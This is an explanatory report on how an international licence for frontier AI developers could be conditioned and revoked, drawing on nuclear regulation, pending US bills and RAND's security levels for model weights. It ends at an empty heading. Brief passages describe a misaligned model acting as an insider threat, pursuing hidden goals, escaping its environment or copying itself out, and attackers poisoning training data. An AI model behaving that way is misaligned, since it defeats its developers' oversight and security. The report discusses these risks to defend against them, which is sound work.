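# Conditions and revocation of an international licence for AI developers

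## The idea of a developer licence and its nuclear model

A developer licence permits a company to train frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. Several proposals would base the licence on an agreement between states, so that a company refused in one country could not get around the refusal by setting up in another. No such international licence exists as of December 2026. The idea draws heavily on nuclear power regulation, under which a company may run a reactor only while it keeps to the terms of its licence, and the regulator can revoke the licence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that look for lessons about AI in the nuclear domain.

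A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Several US laws and bills identify frontier developers by the amount of arithmetic used in training, and set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is the chips and data centres that do this arithmetic, whether the developer owns or rents them. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, which are stored as files. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A large part of the difficulty of revocation is that a company that lost its licence would still have these files.

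A licence also differs from a one-off approval because the holder must keep meeting its conditions. The conditions usually proposed are that the holder secure the model weights, report to the regulator, give notice of incidents, admit inspectors and run a safety management system. If the holder breaches a condition, the licensing body, which could be national or international, can suspend the licence temporarily or revoke it permanently.

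### What the licence attaches to

A government could require a licence for the hardware used to build a frontier model, for training the model, or for releasing it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) illustrated this with the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as it then stood. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also described the alternative of a developer licence, a single licence that a company obtains before frontier work begins and keeps only by meeting requirements throughout training and release.

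*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, splits the permission into three licences: a training licence for models above 10^25 operations, a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and an application licence for firms that build on a licensed model. Applications that add no significant capability would get automatic approval. The compute threshold is low. A data centre running continuously at 10^17 operations a second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many data centres that could not train a frontier model in any useful time, and would require their owners to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

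One reason to license the company rather than each model is that some dangers arise before a model is released. Smith gives the example of a data centre with weak security, from which a competing country could steal a model soon after training. A rule that applied only at release would not prevent the theft. Another reason is that a licence for a model is only as reliable as the tests the model has to pass. In 2024 Smith called the science of evaluating AI very young, noting that leading developers kept finding new capabilities and faults after release. Testing has not obviously caught up since then. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, said that oversight gets harder as the models get more powerful. A regulator that cannot certify a model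 with confidence can still assess whether its developer would notice trouble and act on it.

A company licence also gives the regulator more leverage, because losing it would halt a whole research programme, while the refusal of a model licence would halt one release. That leverage is awkward to use, though, because revocation would also harm the businesses that build on the developer's models. Companies are also hard to license because they form subsidiaries, merge, and rent chips from other companies that the licence does not bind. Smith also worried that sprawling requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks the burden would be small, because only a few companies can afford frontier training and compliance would cost them a small fraction of what development does. This is a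 better answer to the concern about cost than to the concern about dominance.

Regulators in other fields often use both kinds of permission together. An airline needs an air operator certificate, which covers its management, maintenance and crews, and each type of aircraft it flies needs its own certificate. Several proposals for regulating AI have the same two layers.

### Three ways to make a licence international

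A licence could become international through direct licensing, audited national licensing or mutual recognition. In practice, these differ in who could revoke it.

Under direct licensing, a treaty body would itself grant licences to companies. The best-known precedent is a failed proposal that Bernard Baruch made to the United Nations for the United States in 1946. It called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and would license and inspect the rest. Hatz collects scholars' explanations for the plan's collapse: Cold War tension, sovereignty, secrecy, domestic manoeuvring, and a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. Hatz also cites Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), who concede the loss of sovereignty and the lack of a modern precedent but think that emerging technologies may call for something of similar scope. Direct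 licensing is attractive for revocation because one body would hold every company to the same standard. But a treaty body has no police, so if a company in California ignored the revocation, only American officers could stop it.

Under audited national licensing, governments would license companies to common standards, and a treaty body would check the governments. Belfield describes how this system might develop in stages. A national regulator would first require companies to give notice of a frontier training run, later to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually to wait for approval. An International AI Agency, built on the network of government AI safety institutes, would then harmonise these national regimes, monitor them and in time try out inspections of data centres. To press states to take part, a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement,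 would bar those without a certified regime from importing advanced AI chips.

Robert Trager and colleagues had already proposed a similar scheme, jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would certify states, which would themselves regulate companies and individual AI projects. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. In both schemes, only national authorities could revoke a company's licence. If a state let a reckless developer keep its licence, the international body could act only against the state, and the loss of chips or trade would affect every AI company there, including the careful ones.

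Mutual recognition needs the least international administration. Each state would license its own companies and accept licences issued by the others. Civil aviation works partly this way. Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, states accept one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them meet the convention's minimum standards. The closest AI proposal is probably O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024). As Hatz summarises it, participating states would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of AI widely and together restrict essential inputs to states outside the group. These commitments do not require a central licensing body. ControlAI's licences could also fit this model, or one with an auditor. National regulators would issue them, and governments would create these regulators by giving their AI safety institutes legal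 powers. Two countries that adopted the scheme would need a rule for a company with a licence in one and a data centre in the other.

The weakness of mutual recognition is that a company can seek out the most lenient licensing body, whose decisions the other states have already agreed to accept. If that body declined to revoke a licence, the other states could only withdraw recognition, which would amount to breaking up the arrangement. Any club of advanced states that controls access to chips also risks dividing countries into haves and have-nots, a complaint critics have made about the nuclear regime.

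The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods, has drafted an alternative to all three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and gather AI chips into monitored facilities. Developers could not earn permission to exceed the cap through good behaviour. MIRI and supporters of licensing disagree about whether any set of conditions could make frontier training acceptable. Licensing assumes that good practice exists and that inspectors can recognise it. If nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, a conscientious licence holder is as dangerous as a careless one, and the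 licence mainly makes the work look respectable.

ControlAI stands somewhere between the two positions. Its regulator would issue licences but would also prohibit some AI outright, even below the thresholds. The prohibitions cover AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI without a sound argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities, AI that escapes its designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. A developer that broke one could lose its licences, have its systems deleted by the regulator and face prosecution. AP describes current frontier models as writing their own internal code, so the last prohibition, read broadly, would outlaw existing practice as soon as it took effect.

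The schemes would treat the same training run very differently. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A new run of that size would be illegal under MIRI's draft, would need a training licence from ControlAI's regulator, and would fall below the American threshold of 10^26.

### What a nuclear operating licence contains

In the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each power reactor, and section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists conditions that form part of every operating licence. Many concern the running of the plant. The holder must carry out a quality assurance programme, keep licensed operators at the controls, and follow security and emergency plans that it may not weaken without the NRC's prior approval. It must also carry insurance to pay for stabilising and cleaning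 up the reactor after an accident, and notify the NRC of specified events within hours. These conditions come from the long-standing text of the NRC's rules, which President Trump ordered to be revised wholesale in May 2025.

Other conditions govern the company's relations with its regulator, and these would transfer to AI with little change. The company may not transfer the licence without the NRC's written consent. The NRC may modify, suspend or revoke the licence for cause, and the company must answer under oath when the NRC requests information to decide whether to do so. The company must report a bankruptcy filing immediately. Rules that the NRC adopts later also bind existing licence holders, although a separate "backfit" rule makes the agency justify most new demands on plants already running. In an emergency, the company may depart from its licence if it must do so immediately to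 protect the public.

Each licence also comes with technical specifications, which include the reactor's safety limits. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.

British practice relies less on rules that the regulator writes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Only a corporate body can hold the licence, which covers a named site and is not transferable. Most of the conditions require the company to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for a particular subject, such as training, emergencies, incidents, maintenance, or changes to the plant or the company's own organisation. Condition 23 requires the company to produce a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that an operation is safe, and to derive from it the limits within which the plant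 must run. Condition 15 requires periodic review of the safety case. Under condition 31, ONR can direct the company to shut down any plant or process on the site.

The British approach suits a field without settled limits, because the company proposes the limits and the regulator judges whether the argument for them holds. The safety case that Belfield would ask a developer for before a training run works the same way. But the regulator must be able to tell a sound argument from one that is only well presented. Smith pointed out that expertise in machine learning is mostly in industry and academia, and that the US government lacks it. A licensing body that could not hire machine learning experts would end up accepting whatever arrangements the company called adequate.

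A regulator needs responses to breaches of licence conditions that are stronger than a letter but less drastic than a shutdown. The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000, turns inspection findings into action through steps that the plant's owner can read beforehand. Inspectors, some of whom work permanently at the plant, report faults. If a fault bears on reactor accidents, staff estimate how much it raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase below one in a million is rated green, one between that and one in 100,000 white, one between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 yellow, and anything higher red. Security and emergency planning are hard to assess this way, so staff mostly use decision charts for them.

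The NRC combines these findings with performance figures that the plant reports, and places the plant in one of five columns of an "action matrix". A plant with nothing worse than green gets routine inspection, and a single white finding brings a supplementary inspection. As findings multiply or worsen, the NRC sends larger teams, examines the plant's safety culture and deals with more senior managers, and it can issue orders. A plant in the last column, for unacceptable performance, is not allowed to operate. With the matrix, the regulator does not have to decide case by case, under pressure, how severe to be. An AI regulator could easily copy the columns but not the probabilities, because no one has a model of AI accidents comparable to the engineering models of core damage. It would have to use decision charts to assign all its colours.

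### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves to states

International law regulates nuclear licensing only lightly. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, to cover civil nuclear power plants on land. Article 7 requires each party to have national safety requirements, a licensing system that forbids operation without a licence, a system of inspection, and enforcement of the licence terms, "including suspension, modification or revocation". Article 9 requires each party to ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. National authorities therefore grant and revoke licences, and no international body can do either.

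The parties to the convention report on their own compliance and question one another at review meetings, which they hold at least every three years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) serves as secretariat. The phrase "an IAEA for AI" can mislead because the agency's inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and do not license reactors or police their safety. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed to tighten the convention, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

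The nuclear regime is a working example of national licences under international audit, but only for the control of nuclear material. Its arrangements for safety are looser. Its model for direct licensing by a treaty body is the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted. Article 9 is still worth borrowing under any of the three designs. If prime responsibility rests with the licence holder, a developer whose model causes harm cannot use as a defence that an inspector examined the model and raised no objection.

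### Where the nuclear model fits badly

Critics have objected to the nuclear comparison for years, and Hatz lists their reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private actors lead its development, experts disagree about the risks, and its progress is fast and uncertain. Some of these differences matter more than others for a licence that can be revoked.

The most serious problem with the nuclear model is that AI weights can be copied. Reactor fuel is heavy, radioactive and countable, so inspectors can seal it and track where it goes when a licence ends. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, and searching a building cannot prove that no other copy exists elsewhere. Advocates of licensing usually respond by proposing to control the hardware instead. Belfield observes that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between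 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, and that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies.

This is a good answer for training, but a weaker one for running an existing model, which takes far less compute. Belfield also grants that his proposals would be much less useful if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Hardware can also be diverted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in the first days of December 2026 over the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

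AI law also lacks agreed safety limits. US rules cap the calculated temperature of a reactor's fuel cladding in a loss-of-coolant accident at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and engineers can explain what happens to the metal above that temperature. The 10^26 threshold in AI law measures the size of a training run. Belfield acknowledges that governments use compute as a proxy because they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. ControlAI's rule that no system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks is the right kind of limit, but it would need an accepted way to measure that intelligence. Without one, a company facing revocation could dispute both the result and the test used to obtain it.

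The speed of AI development makes both problems worse. A US reactor licence runs for up to 40 years, and the plant is recognisably the same at the end of that time. In 2024 Belfield could assume that a company would carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year, which makes the run convenient to regulate. But developers now also change their products from month to month, through further training, new tools and new ways of deploying the same weights, so any licence condition that describes the product will soon be out of date. This is an argument for conditions on how the company makes and checks its changes, and so for licensing the company.

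Hatz's defence of the analogy survives these objections. The analogy gives researchers a vocabulary and makes ambitious proposals possible to discuss, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Many parts of a nuclear licence, such as sworn answers, consent to transfers and a published scale of escalating responses, do not depend on physical material, but the parts that would make revocation effective do.

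### The position in December 2026

The strongest arrangement between the US government and the developers is voluntary. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. AP reports that it centres on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external auditors. Trump favours what he calls "self-policing". Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have proposed several schemes closer to a national licence, and some Republicans may join them.

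| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | What needs permission | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Introduced 3 December | Release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| National AI Charter Act (Rep. Jayapal) | Framework without bill text | Operating as an AI company; releasing a high-risk system | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new charter authority for the rest |
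| Ban Superintelligence Act (Reps. Casar and Ocasio-Cortez, Sen. Sanders) | House bill | Work on "advanced" AI | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | No licence, but the government may block a release | Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Revised version | No developer licence; outside evaluators need one | New regulator in the Commerce Department |

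Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act in a release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime for advanced models, which would need approval before release, and they think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The regulator would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators working under government oversight. On this description, the Act would license models rather than developers. A developer whose model failed could not release it but could still train another, though the government could block that one too.

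Pramila Jayapal's framework is the closest thing in American politics to a licence for AI companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a scheme modelled on the oversight of national banks. A company would need a federal charter to operate and would have to win reapproval every ten years. Each quarter, executives would certify safety and compliance under penalty of perjury, much as a reactor's owner answers the NRC under oath. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. High-risk systems would still need their own approval after tests in isolated government facilities, so the company and its product would be approved separately, as in aviation.

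Ten years is a long time between charter approvals in this field. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Belfield puts the compute behind GPT-4 at 10,000 times that of GPT-2. A charter granted in 2019 would not come up for reapproval until 2029. Most oversight would therefore depend on the quarterly certificates, the inspectors and the approval of individual systems.

The framework would also forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Jayapal confirms that Amazon would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Developers would have to use data centres owned by others, so a regulator could ask those owners to help enforce a revocation. But as Broadband Breakfast notes, the framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell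 which firms would need a charter.

The Ban Superintelligence Act goes further in one respect, since developers would need permits for the work itself, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. They would also have to give the new department full access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed. The SAFE AI Act contains no licence, but Hashim and colleagues judge it stronger than the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a developer would take effect almost immediately. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by Rep.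 Trahan's office (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organisations that assess developers. Developers would need no licence, but they would have to register, report incidents and have safety frameworks that met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

None of these schemes depends on a treaty, and none has become law. Bills from the present Congress lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so Schiff and the other sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

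## Security standards for model weights and research secrets

Proposals for licence conditions usually list security first, because the other conditions would fail if a model's weights were stolen. A thief would not report incidents or admit inspectors, and could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, set out the case for protecting weights and is the starting point for most later work. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time,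 and nobody can recover the copies.

The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so moving them takes time and may set off an alarm. Research secrets are much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a few lines of code or a short conversation can give one away. If a licence protected only weights, a rival who learned the method could still train a comparable model in a country outside the agreement.

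*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also covers the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out. An attacker could plant a hidden flaw through the data, or train an imitation of the model on its answers. A security condition therefore has to address tampering as well as theft.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords, bribery, planting job applicants and armed break-ins. The attackers include amateurs, criminal groups, disgruntled employees and the intelligence services of large states. Experts RAND consulted disagreed about many of these threats but generally agreed that insiders were a serious one.

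An AI model may itself be an insider threat. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies use their most advanced models internally before outsiders see them, often to automate AI research. A model that covertly pursued its own goals could exploit that position undetected. They recommend tests for such behaviour before internal use, and rules on which staff may use the model and for what. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as an insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of it, but their draft contains no measures specific to models. Some of those defences would apply to a model, such as a cap on outgoing data, which works whoever is sending. Staff vetting and locked doors would help less, since the model already runs on the machines that hold its weights.

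### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined each security level (SL) by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. It drew up minimum measures for each level after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive files; basic staff training |
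| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; approval by several people; break-in tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that keep weights encrypted outside the processor; no personal devices nearby |
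| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; hardware and software from in-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |

RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the details of SL3 and the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must reduce the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens. A licence condition set at SL4 or SL5 would therefore rest on judgements that experts dispute.

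RAND's experts disagreed about limiting the flow of outgoing data, and both sides had a point, depending on what the model was for. If the weights take up two terabytes and the system can send out no more than one megabyte a second, stealing the whole file would take about 23 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. A token of English text is about four bytes, so the same connection could carry 250,000 tokens a second to customers. That is ample for a research group but far too little for a popular chatbot, whose developer would have to raise the limit and so make theft faster.

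In 2024 RAND judged security level 5 (SL5) "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. RAND also warned that its lists of security measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A licensing body therefore could not simply copy them into a licence.

### What others have built on the levels

Developers and officials quickly adopted RAND's terms for security levels. Google DeepMind matched the security tiers in its safety framework to RAND's levels. A published *Safety and Security Framework* for deciding whether to go ahead with a model requires protection that meets at least the SL3 goal.

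The most detailed work concerns SL5. A March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues of the SL5 Task Force adds requirements to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025, and its contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The target date is 2028 or 2029.

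Under the draft, a developer would do its frontier research on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave would occupy one building and run only code that the developer had tested and signed. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. Staff would fall into five vetting tiers, and only pairs of top-tier staff could enter the protected areas without an escort.

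A regulator could not use the draft without changing who is responsible for accreditation. The draft assigns it to the company's own chief security officer, while the rules for secret government facilities, on which the draft is based, assign it to a government official.

American standard-setters are working on the lower levels too. NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, held a workshop in July with talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on the SL5 draft. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft on threats to AI data centres, came out the same month and was open for comment until 25 September. According to a law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft makes basic recommendations and carries out a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for standards for high-security data centres. The recommendations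 are still some way short of rules an inspector could enforce.

For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of their own, matched to the same attackers. Their main tool is compartmentalisation, which ensures that few people ever see a complete idea. They let each organisation decide which ideas deserve protection. A licensing body could not leave that decision to companies, because they have commercial reasons to classify everything, including safety findings that their competitors ought to see.

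### A list of controls or an attacker to defeat

A licensing body could write the security condition as a list of controls, such as keeping weights on servers and requiring two people to approve access, or it could describe an attacker that the company must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does both for reactors, but the described attacker, which it calls the design basis threat, is the more distinctive part.

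The NRC's rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may have automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb, help from an insider and the means to attack the plant's computers. The public text omits numbers and other specifics, which the NRC shares with plant owners in confidence. Each owner designs a defence, and a 2005 law required the NRC to test it with a mock attack at least every three years. The attackers carry laser-fitted weapons and try to reach a "target set", a group of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. For an AI developer, the target set would be a complete copy of the weights and the key that decrypts it.

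Compliance with a list of security controls is simple to test. An auditor records where the weights are stored, reads the access logs, interviews staff and marks each control as present or absent. Two auditors should reach the same answer, which matters if a company may go to court over a lost licence. But a company can have every control on the list and still be breached by a method the list doesn't cover. RAND makes the related point that strong security in one place does not make up for weak security in another. For example, an attacker could steal a forgotten second copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server, however well the first copy is protected.

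A standard that describes the attacker a developer must withstand avoids this problem because only the result counts, but testing gets harder as the attacker gets stronger. Thiergart and colleagues define the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. A test team of 20 people working for two months would put in 40 person-months, compared with 24,000 for 1,000 people working for two years. A state can also blackmail an employee or spend three years getting a friend hired, which testers could not do.

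Regulators can narrow the gap by giving testers a head start. RAND's measures for SL3 include testing by an elite outside team that sees the system's design and code and also plays the part of an insider. A regulator could also tell the company to assume that the attacker already has an employee's password and can exploit an unknown flaw in its software. If the team reaches the weights, the defence has clearly failed. If it does not, the regulator has learned much less and would still want the list as a check on what the team did not try.

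*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care. Under its strictest option, a federal institute would set both the controls companies must use and the outcomes they must achieve, inspect in person and run its own break-in tests. The paper rates this option highest for both security and the burden on companies.

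In 2004, the US nuclear industry's trade association hired a company that also supplied the guards at many nuclear plants to play the attackers in security tests. A 2005 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to deal with such conflicts of interest. An AI regulator would immediately face the same problem, because few teams can competently attack a frontier developer, and developers are their natural customers.

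The wording of a security condition also affects how the licensing body responds to a theft. If the condition lists required controls, the body checks whether the company had them in place. If it instead requires protection against a described attacker, the body must also determine whether the thief was stronger than that attacker, and the intelligence services that know may not want to say so publicly. A list is therefore a clearer basis for revoking a licence, and mock attacks are better used to find weaknesses early.

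### What developers claim, and what outsiders know

Developers describe their security aims more readily than they prove they have met them. When Anthropic tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It said these were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Such a claim can be useful to a licensing body because it specifies which attackers the controls are meant to stop. However, the public cannot check it, and companies have an obvious reason not to publish the details needed to do so.

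Outside estimates of developers' security vary. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, which is not meant to hold off states. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which fails SL2, and that companies do not publicly state which level they meet. Both accounts could be right about different companies, or about different models at the same company. An independent inspector with access to the systems could settle the matter, and compulsory audits would be the first step.

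The same newsletter describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began its limited release. It also mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. As described, neither incident involved copying the weights. A developer can shut out an outsider who is only using a model on its servers, but it cannot take back information about its methods, so the OpenAI case is more worrying for a licence.

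The contractor's part in the Anthropic case raises the question of whom the licence should cover. RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. If the licence bound only the developer, it would need a condition making the developer responsible for everyone it gives access to.

### What current law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, is more specific. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This goal is similar to a design basis threat, except that the company defines the threat itself. The signatory then adopts security measures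 to meet the goal, including some to prevent a model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), from 2028 developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes the cybersecurity of unreleased weights. An independent auditor will check each year whether the company substantially complies. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small compared with the reported cost of training GPT-4.

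The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a similar clause. A large developer must explain in its framework how it secures nonpublic weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer", and an outside auditor must check every year that the developer follows the framework. A company that promised little could pass this audit easily. But the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks, due within 180 days of enactment, could include a security level. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge, at least every six months, whether the measures are good enough and whether the company follows them.

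However, the bill sets a loose standard for risk mitigation, which is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore approve weak security for a very useful model, even though such models are the most attractive to steal.

The Illinois and House clauses mention weights but not research secrets. Both laws would also require developers to report certain unauthorised access to weights quickly. None of the three regimes specifies a RAND level. A licence condition set at SL3 and tested by a regulator would already be stricter than any of them.

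### The price of high security

RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. For example, under the SL5 draft, researchers would work on an isolated network, and those who needed the weights directly would have to wait for the company to test and sign their code. Companies might also be unable to spread a training run over distant sites. The restrictions would affect safety researchers who study the inside of a model as much as anyone, because they need direct access to the weights. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels to restrict remote work, travel and communication.

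Some security difficulties are specific to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Stopping a cluster to investigate an alarm also wastes expensive computing time, which gives managers a reason to delay.

The burden is smaller if the strictest rules apply only to the most dangerous models, as Thiergart and colleagues intend with their enclaves, and experiments on less dangerous models continue elsewhere. It also matters less to any one company if its competitors face it too, which is an argument for making the condition international. Neither point removes the burden at SL5, because RAND found that companies could not yet serve a model to the public while meeting that level. A developer required to reach it now would have to keep its best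 models for internal use.

Few companies, and possibly none, could meet SL5 without a government's help. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting of staff can ever be enough, and note that current AI chips fall short of their requirements. The NRC faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors. Under a long-standing rule, a reactor's owner need not provide defences against attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The NRC set the design basis threat at what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and left defence against anything stronger to the government.

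An AI licence that required SL5 today would require far more of a company than the law requires of a nuclear plant, and would in practice be a ban. A licensing body could require SL3 immediately and set deadlines for SL4. Setting deadlines for SL5 makes sense only if governments take on part of the work. Nevo proposes a national effort of that kind in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, also expects AI models to strengthen weaker attackers. If so, criminals may soon be able to do what only states can do now, and a fixed list of SL3 controls would no longer stop the attackers it is meant to stop. The licensing body would have to update the list regularly so that it still protects against the same class of attacker.

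### One standard among rivals

A common security standard has to apply to companies whose governments spy on one another. An inspector who examined a developer's defences closely enough to certify them would learn in detail how they work, and neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other's nationals carry out such an inspection.

International oversight of nuclear security is limited. The IAEA recommends that each state define its own design basis threat, a description of the attackers its defences must withstand. It sends expert missions to review a state's protection only when that state invites them, and their reports are normally confidential. An AI agreement could work similarly, with national teams running the mock attacks. The treaty body would approve the description of the attacker and learn when each test took place and whether the company passed. That would keep the defences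 secret, but a government that wanted to protect its leading company could falsely report that it had passed.

Governments have more reason to agree on SL3 than on SL4 or SL5. Every state is safer if criminals and terrorists cannot steal anyone's model, so a treaty could plausibly require SL3 everywhere and even fund joint training of test teams. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop theft by states, so a treaty requiring them would commit each government to helping protect its rivals' companies from its own spies. Some governments might accept that in return for the same protection, but they would have few ways to confirm that they had received it.

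RAND expects developers to have much more trouble protecting their weights in countries where intelligence services use the power of the state against companies on their own soil. No security standard can remove this problem, because such a government could take a copy of the weights from a company that met every condition of its licence, and would also be responsible for enforcing that licence.

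## Routine reports and incident notices

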